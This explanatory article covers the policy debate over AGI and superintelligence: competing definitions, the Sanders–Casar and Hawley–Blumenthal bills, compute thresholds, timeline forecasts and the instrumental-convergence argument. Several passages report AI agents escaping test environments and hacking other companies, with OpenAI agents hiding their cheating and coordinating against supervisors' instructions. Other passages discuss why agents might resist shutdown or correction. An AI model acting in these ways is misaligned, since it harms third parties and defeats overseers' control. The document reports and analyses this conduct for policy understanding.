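# Artificial general intelligence as a policy concern: why some legislators and executives worry about it more than current systems

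## What the dispute is about and how it began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human. Some legislators, heads of government and company executives make the priority argument, that governments should deal with AGI, and the stronger systems that might follow it, ahead of the AI people already use. Critics answer with the distraction argument, that concern about AGI takes attention and protection away from people whom AI already harms.

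In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains. Sanders told the Associated Press that AI smarter than people "could act independently of human control" (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, want to focus on the harm AI already causes. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list wrongful arrests first among existing dangers and call the power to wipe out humanity "imagined". In one wrongful arrest, police in Florida had Jalil Richardson arrested in North Carolina, 400 miles from the crime, after face-recognition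 software scored him as an 85 percent match for a suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges only after he had spent nearly three months in jail, as Lancaster (2026) reported in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail*.

A person can accept both that Richardson suffered a serious injustice and that superintelligence would be dangerous. The dispute is mostly about which problem a legislature with limited time, staff and money should take up first. It is also about whether work on one problem takes away from work on the other.

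### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks count and how skilled a human the system must match. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, defines it as a system whose behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". Looser definitions require this only for most tasks.

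Superintelligence would go beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a computer system whose thinking is far better than people's "in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). In the usual account, AGI would lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing AI, each generation builds a better one, and the pace no longer depends on human researchers. Legal drafters do not always keep the two terms apart. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

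A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This group changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 belonged to it in March 2023 but had long since dropped out by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. Current systems are all the AI already deployed, from facial recognition and hiring software to chatbots and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). A frontier model becomes a current system when its developer releases it, so people who worry about "frontier AI" and people who worry about "AI in use today" are sometimes talking about the same product.

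Present harms are those that current systems already cause, such as misidentification and discrimination. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of essential systems. Existential risk, a narrower category, is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed many millions would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild.

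Neither kind of risk is specific to AGI by definition. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) mentions a threat report in which the AI company Anthropic described criminals and state-sponsored groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. People could cause a catastrophe by misusing an existing model in this way, even if no machine escaped human control. The danger most closely tied to AGI is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

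### Four questions behind two labels

Participants commonly sort these worries into "long-term" and "present" (or "near-term"). The labels refer to time, but they usually also imply judgements about how large a harm is, how certain it is, and who suffers it.

The usual examples of present and future harm differ in timing, certainty, scale and who is harmed, so it is easy to miss which difference matters to a critic. A false arrest has already happened, is beyond doubt, and ruins the life of one person, who often has little power to resist. Extinction lies in the future, is uncertain, and would affect everyone. A critic who insists on "present harms first" may do so because those harms are certain, in which case better evidence about AGI should move her. But if her reason is that the victims are people whom the law already protects badly, even a good forecast about AGI won't move her much.

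Harms that have already happened can also be very large. Time has described how the Dutch tax authority, relying on risk profiles made with AI, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, demanded large repayments and pushed them into poverty. Systems far from superintelligent can also do severe harm to individuals. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, quoted in Werdmuller (2023), *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, pointed out that self-driving cars with faulty pedestrian tracking can already kill.

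An event in July 2026 makes the four questions easier to distinguish. Barrett recounts that swarms of autonomous AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. This was a present harm, with a particular company as the victim and damage well short of catastrophe. It is also evidence about future harm, because unauthorized access by these agents is a small instance of what people fear from far more capable ones. That larger harm would come later, and would be less certain and much more widespread. A legislator could classify the episode as a present harm or a sign of future harm, and could regulate it for either reason.

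Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to the labels on similar grounds. They argue that "near term" is inaccurate because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can belittle people by suggesting they are short-sighted. They add that "long term" flatters its users as far-sighted, and that problems of controlling AI might do significant harm within a decade. The July intrusion came less than two years after they wrote that. It makes "long term" a poor name for the whole class of control problems, though it was not the sort of disaster that worries Sanders.

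### From 2016 to 2026

The idea that machines might surpass their makers is much older than the policy dispute. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow once a machine could design better machines. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Others thought this warning premature. Brookings cites a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng in 2015, comparing worry about existential risk to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

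The White House held public workshops in 2016 before the United States government took a position that October. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, many speakers wanted to prioritize short-term concerns over AGI. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who opened the proceedings, argued that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later and that current effort should go to issues such as jobs and privacy.

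The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, took the same position. Its committee on technology concluded that fears of General AI (its name for AGI) becoming superintelligent "should have little impact on current policy". In its report, the committee described how self-improving machines might surpass people and leave them "extinct at worst", and acknowledged that it is prudent to pay some attention to the possibility. But the council gave two reasons why such concerns should not be the main driver of AI policy.

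The first reason was that the council accepted what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades", although a footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. The second was that government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council thought that dealing with the milder problems would build the capacity to deal with the extreme ones.

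The argument about policy is the better of the two because it does not depend on a forecast. It assumes, however, that no serious proposal serves only one of the concerns. That was a fair description of the proposals in 2016, but it no longer is. A permanent ban on superintelligence, for example, makes sense only if the fears have some basis, and it would not have helped Jalil Richardson.

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" its signatories asked. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and was the first large public demand to slow AI down, but some of its fiercest opponents were researchers who also wanted to restrain the industry. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina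 McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a sharp reply within days. Their 2021 paper, "Stochastic Parrots", had likened language models to parrots that string words together without regard to meaning. According to Bristow and colleagues, these and other critics complained that the letter gave disproportionate attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms that the AI industry was already causing.

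Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed, many of them leaders in the industry. The statement didn't call for a pause or any other specific action, which must have made it easier to sign. The industry signatures made Hanna and Bender suspicious. They saw the same pattern in the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden that summer, which in their view hinted at "theoretical apocalyptic threats" instead of real ones.

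Official interest then rose and fell. International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, but at the Paris summit in February 2025 governments turned away from existential risk. Brookings welcomed the change. Its July 2025 commentary accepts that existential risk is real and that developers will eventually have to deal with it, but ranks it below more urgent harms, arguing in part that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at a technician's level. That is no longer true. In late 2026, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, urged Congress to act on automated AI research, calling the potential threat "significant and time-sensitive".

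By then the subject had entered ordinary politics. At a routine meet-and-greet with a congresswoman in suburban New Jersey in September 2026, Barrett heard neighbours ask about data centres and about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office had announced a coming bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Associated Press thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but reported that likely presidential candidates for 2028 were hurrying to publish their own AI plans. Sanders had just attended a conference on the issue alongside Steve Bannon, the former adviser to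 President Trump.

### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues find a real disagreement behind what many participants have seen as a contest between two teams. In the caricature they describe, an "Ethics" camp cares about bias and inequality and thinks the technology is overhyped, while an "Alignment" camp cares about extinction and believes the hype. The actual disagreement is partly about what developers will be able to build. People near the Alignment pole think this will eventually include agents nobody can control, and people near the Ethics pole consider the chance of that negligible for the foreseeable future. They also differ in values, as one side tends to count everyone, including future generations, while the other tends to attend first to those who are worst off now.

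Even so, both groups tend to think that technology companies do not take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. Some of the problems they study also have a common origin. The *Time* essay traces many present harms to the fact that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, citing a system meant to allocate health care by need that discriminated against Black patients. Researchers who worry about superintelligence start from the same fact.

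Many people worry about both current systems and artificial general intelligence. In *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?*, Casar told Wright (2026) that the three most pressing risks from AI are "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction". Before sponsoring the superintelligence ban, he introduced bills against AI-driven "surveillance pricing" and to make AI companies pay for their data centres' electricity.

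People who disagree about the dangers of AGI can still distrust the same companies. Sanders's office says the ban he wants would stop "AI oligarchs". Gebru thinks the dangers of the technology he wants to ban are overblown, but in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused executives of marketing their products as "superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves.

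Others give priority to neither concern. Think Big, a political action committee that Wright describes, supports Democratic candidates with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and campaigns on the danger that America might lose its lead.

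## How bills and governments define AGI and superintelligence

A law about AGI or superintelligence applies only to systems that fit its definition, and definitions vary in what they measure. Some compare a system's performance with people's. Others are based on how much paid work it can do, what dangerous abilities it has, or how much computing was used to train it. The strongest models of late 2026 meet some of these definitions but not others, because their abilities are very uneven.

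### What the strongest models can do

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A month later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s and an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

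Models of the same generation do much worse at ordinary professional work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

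The research group Epoch AI set a harder test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the key findings.

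Some of the year's mathematical results came from internal models that the companies have not released, while Anthropic's and Epoch's scores are for models the public can use. The gap within any single model may therefore be smaller than comparing these results suggests.

### Performance compared with people

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines AGI by levels rather than a single threshold. It rates a system on how well it performs and how general it is. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A chess program can be superhuman within its narrow field, but a general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical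 tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and found no system at the time that was Competent across such a range. They thought the Competent level came closest to what most people had meant by AGI and equated the Superhuman level with superintelligence.

Late-2026 models are clearly not superhuman in general, since Epoch's staff outperform them. It is harder to say whether they are Competent. Epoch employs specialists, and its standard is probably well above that of the median skilled adult, so a model could fail every Epoch task and still qualify. The Remote Labor Index doesn't show whether models are Competent either, because it compares each result with one professional's work and gives no percentile.

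Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues proposed a numerical score in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of what that involves comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. It gives ten broad abilities:

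- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is worth 10 of the 100 points, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from its experience as a person does.

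Each ability is capped at ten points, and GPT-5 already had all ten for mathematics, so a model that proves the local smoothing conjecture scores no higher on that part of the test. Whether a late-2026 model is AGI by this definition depends on its weakest areas, especially memory, and the year's mathematical results are not evidence about those. The total can also mislead, because a system with perfect marks in nine abilities and no lasting memory would score 90, which sounds close to human, but few employers would keep a worker who forgot each day what they had learned the day before.

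### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The models of late 2026 do not meet this definition. Fable 5.2 equalled or beat the professional on fewer than half of the freelance projects, and the charter requires a system to outperform people, not just equal them. The index also includes only projects that a freelancer can deliver by computer. Much valuable work, such as nursing and plumbing, is physical, so even a score of 90 percent would not show that a system met the charter's definition.

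A contract can define AGI more exactly. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined it as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. An auditor can check a profit figure, but profit depends on prices and competition as well as on what the system can do.

Economic definitions suit legislators who worry mainly about unemployment, but they are much less useful to those who worry about catastrophe, because a model could help someone make a pathogen without being good at most jobs.

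### The abilities named in the two bills

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Senate. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics, or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them:

- It can work on its own "for long stretches of time", pursuing broad goals in settings that nobody has narrowly defined for it.
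- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to alter or improve itself unaided, to a degree that "could plausibly circumvent human control".

A system must have all three. The performance requirement is close to the usual definition of AGI, so the bill's definition of "superintelligence" is less demanding than Bostrom's.

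There is a good case that current agents have the first characteristic. In the July 2026 intrusion, more than a thousand OpenAI agents got out of a safety exercise and broke into another firm, Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment, according to Axios. The self-modification clause is easy to satisfy because its drafters qualified it with "potentially" and "plausibly", and a model that writes software well could in principle rewrite some of the programs that control it. The evidence is mixed on the remaining requirement, performance "across most domains or tasks". A prosecutor could cite the mathematics, but a company's lawyer could cite Epoch's results and would probably have the stronger argument today. However, the bill doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with or how to count domains.

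The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity", in the words of Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Associated Press, which received the bill first, described the second criterion as "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity" (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)).

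By both accounts, the bill is narrower in one respect than the summary Sanders and Casar issued three weeks earlier. The ban described in that summary also covered systems that only match people, so it would have applied to AGI. If the bill's test is "exceeds", this part of its ban does not cover those systems.

The Sanders–Casar bill joins its criteria with "or", so the ability to destroy or disempower humanity is enough by itself, while Hawley and Blumenthal require every characteristic on their list. A system could be mediocre at most human tasks and still fall under the Sanders–Casar ban. This fits the sponsors' purpose, because a system need not be good at writing essays or doing accounts to be dangerous.

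The strongest current models outperform people in parts of mathematics but not across domains generally, so on an ordinary reading they don't meet the first part of the definition. No one has shown that a model could destroy humanity, and no one could test for that ability directly, because conclusive proof would require the destruction to happen.

The bill therefore also bans systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacities to deceive people, to change the system's own functions, and to give "uplift" to someone designing a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Evaluators can look for these in a laboratory before a system causes serious harm.

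Existing models probably have at least one of these capacities. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination while acknowledging to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. That is deception on a plain reading. Self-modification is less clear, and depends on whether editing the software around a model counts as changing "its own functions".

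It is also uncertain how much models help people build weapons. Anthropic has described people using its models to design bombs and pathogens, but these attempts do not prove that the models helped much. Anthropic also offers one underlying model under two names: Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos 5.2, which is available to approved organisations. If the underlying model could help with a weapon but Fable's safeguards block the answer, a regulator would have to decide whether Fable has the capacity. S.2938 and the Sanders–Casar summary both include the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", which suggests that Fable has the capacity if its safeguards are easy to remove.

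The precursor list could therefore affect products already on sale, while the ban on superintelligence probably applies to no publicly available system. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". How accurate his claim about the bill is depends on how much deception or uplift would trigger the ban.

S.2938's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is also too broad. It includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" or works beyond the scope its designers intended. This arguably covers a chatbot that ignores a request to answer in French as well as one that disables its own off switch. The definition of "scheming behavior" is narrower, covering behaviour meant to deceive designers or operators, for instance by hiding a system's true capabilities or trying to subvert shutdown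 mechanisms.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also classifies models by their abilities. The Congressional Research Service says that the order creates a category of "covered frontier models" for national-security oversight but does not establish formal licensing. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency are to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models fall into this category, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test. Companies also cannot check for themselves whether a model qualifies, although participants in the voluntary scheme may ask in advance.

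### Training compute as a stand-in

The duties in S.2938 apply to developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", which the bill defines as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, whether or not the system meets the bill's definition of superintelligence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets the same threshold for a "frontier model". The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth as many.

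Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test, and because a number leaves little to argue about in court. But it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach this year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year, which a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss, and less than 3 × 10²⁴ the year after.

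In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below the threshold for "advanced" in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, regardless of what they can do. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. That process is slow relative to a sixfold annual change.

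The compute threshold also limits what the bill can do about present harms. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties", which could include wrongful arrests after false face matches. But the testing programme covers only systems above the threshold, and face-recognition software takes a tiny fraction of that computing power to train.

### One name for all AI

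While Congress was considering bills that single out superintelligence, the White House applied the term to AI in general. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had complained a week earlier that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. The order's stated reason is the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities", as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

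The order, however, uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition sets no threshold of ability, so it includes every model of late 2026 as well as the face-recognition software that matched Jalil Richardson.

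The order changes vocabulary but not the wording of existing statutes, regulations or contracts, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Wiley warned that federal terms might diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes. The law could change later, because the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a statutory definition of SI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

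Compliance has been patchy. Giella found a State Department page that calls a supply-chain agreement the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for a frontier model that "is close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence".

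Differing definitions cause more trouble in public debate than in court, where judges apply the statute's own definition. A voter who hears that the government promotes Super Intelligence and that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think both terms mean the same thing.

### Is AGI too vague to regulate?

Some critics think these difficulties are a reason to drop the terms. Gizmodo calls "superintelligence", like "AGI", "a nebulous term without a clear-cut definition". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue that "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus, since people who use the word often have different goals in mind. They also say it makes choices about what AI should be for seem like technical questions, when those choices involve values and politics. They want researchers to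 state specific goals and let more communities help choose them.

Part of their paper's argument about research also applies to legislation. Choosing whether AGI means matching a well-educated adult or outperforming workers partly involves deciding which human abilities matter. Vagueness is also more serious in a criminal statute than in a research agenda. American courts can strike down a criminal law so unclear that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and the Sanders–Casar bill would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

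The usual reply is that a law need not mention AGI. It can refer instead to an amount of computing, an ability or a kind of harm, and California's act does all three. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is a much lower bar than the term usually implies. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a frontier model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A court can apply this definition without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent.

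This reply works well for rules about testing, disclosure and security. Those rules can use a rough threshold, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation. It works less well for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which has to separate forbidden systems from permitted ones before anyone has built a forbidden one. Regulators can test for precursor characteristics, but only if the law also sets a limit for each. A law that bans any capacity to deceive will probably ban the chatbots that millions of people already use.

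## The argument for putting AGI first, premise by premise

People who want to restrict superintelligence before anyone has built it know that it is hard to define. They accept that difficulty because they think waiting would be worse. They seldom lay out the whole priority argument in one place, but it needs five premises:

1. AI that rivals human abilities may arrive within years.
2. People may fail to control it, or may misuse it.
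3. The harm could be vast and irreversible.
4. Safeguards take years to build and have to come before the danger.
5. An hour of a lawmaker's time therefore prevents more harm when it goes to AGI than when it goes to current systems.

The last premise is a comparison, and a person can accept everything before it and still reject it.

### AI that rivals people may arrive within years

Some of the shortest forecasts come from people who recently gave longer ones. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, once suggested a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

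Patel starts with what AI is already doing to AI research. After three months inside Anthropic, the independent evaluation group METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that its heavy use of AI probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of AI users among the researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. METR's finding is the most informative of the three, because OpenAI's figure measures only spending and Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading. But METR's finding covers only well-scoped tasks, where current models are at their best.

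Patel's other main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to. They want to know whether a change in method makes training cheaper or a model smarter. They can find out by trying it, and current AI is very good at trying many things.

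In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the same chance above 50 percent and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would take over the whole AI research process in 2027.

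They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep finding large improvements with a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. If they could, they might make ten years of progress in six months. But if most improvements require large experiments, a million artificial researchers would spend much of their time waiting to use the same chips.

Erdil's figures weaken the premise less than they might seem to. A one-in-five chance within a little over two years is high compared with most things legislators prepare for, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that either of their estimates is high enough for society to need a plan. Erdil's median of 2040 is also at the early end of what experts expected more than a decade ago. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the median respondent to a poll from 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence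 around 2040 to 2050.

Other groups of forecasters are just as divided. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Their forecasts of that year's benchmark scores were about right, but volunteers for such an exercise probably take short timelines more seriously than most people do. *Introducing LEAP* reports that an expert panel gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. One reader objected that the organisers had probably misreported the answers to this question, so those percentages may be wrong.

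Many people who use AI at work doubt all of this. One reader told Patel that he used it every day and saw no sign of it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) conceded that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and called it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. These concessions fit the uneven results of the strongest models. However, the premise is only that this may happen, and the sceptics' own probabilities are high enough to support that.

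The newest surveys of AI researchers focus more on what they want or fear than on when they expect AGI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of those surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. About a year earlier, a team at University College London had surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was not their main concern. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but the findings are compatible even if it didn't, since a researcher can want slower development because of cyberattacks or lost jobs rather than existential risk.

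### People may fail to control it, or may misuse it

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning behind the fear of losing control. The reasoning begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. The fear does not depend on the machine being conscious or hating people.

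Suppose a company gives a very capable agent the goal of raising its sales. If someone switches the agent off, it will sell nothing more, so the agent has a reason to stay on. More money, computing power and access to other people's accounts would also help it sell more. An agent with the goal of proving theorems or cleaning a river would have much the same reasons to stay on and to gain these resources. If an agent's owners noticed a mistake and tried to change its goal, the change would stop it from achieving its current goal, so it would have a reason to resist. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reason to want the same means, which philosophers call *instrumental convergence*.

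Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and a number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much it cares about later rewards. They define the power an agent has in state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can earn from *s* onward if it always acts optimally, with later rewards counting for less, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the agent's ability to achieve whatever goals it turns out to have.

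A small example shows how the theorem works. A patient agent can enter either a shutdown state, where it stays for ever, or a room with nine states, where it can settle in any one. If ten different rewards are assigned at random to the ten states, shutdown gets the best reward one time in ten. The other nine times, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one choice leaves open at least the options that another does, allowing for relabelling, at least as many assignments of rewards favour the first choice as the second.

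Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorem but denies that it is enough to support the argument. He argues that power could be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and that agents could pursue it without continuing until they have permanently disempowered humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

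He also objects to counting possible goals, because the count includes every goal an agent could have in theory, while training makes some goals far more likely than others. A person who helps an old woman across the road could in theory have had values that led him to rob her, but that does not mean he narrowly avoided becoming a robber.

Thorstad then tests the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. With 90 such states and nine in the room, the state with the highest reward would be a harmless one ten times in eleven. Either engineers have an easy way to make dangerous agents retire, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a real agent will do. Thorstad leans towards the second conclusion, which seems right. Turner's theorem explains why an agent might resist shutdown,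 but it does not give the probability that a trained system would.

The less formal case for misalignment uses examples. In one, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that systems trained on most of what people have written are unlikely to misread an instruction so badly.

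He published in June 2026, and events over the following months tested his conclusion. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment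 in those four cases.

Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

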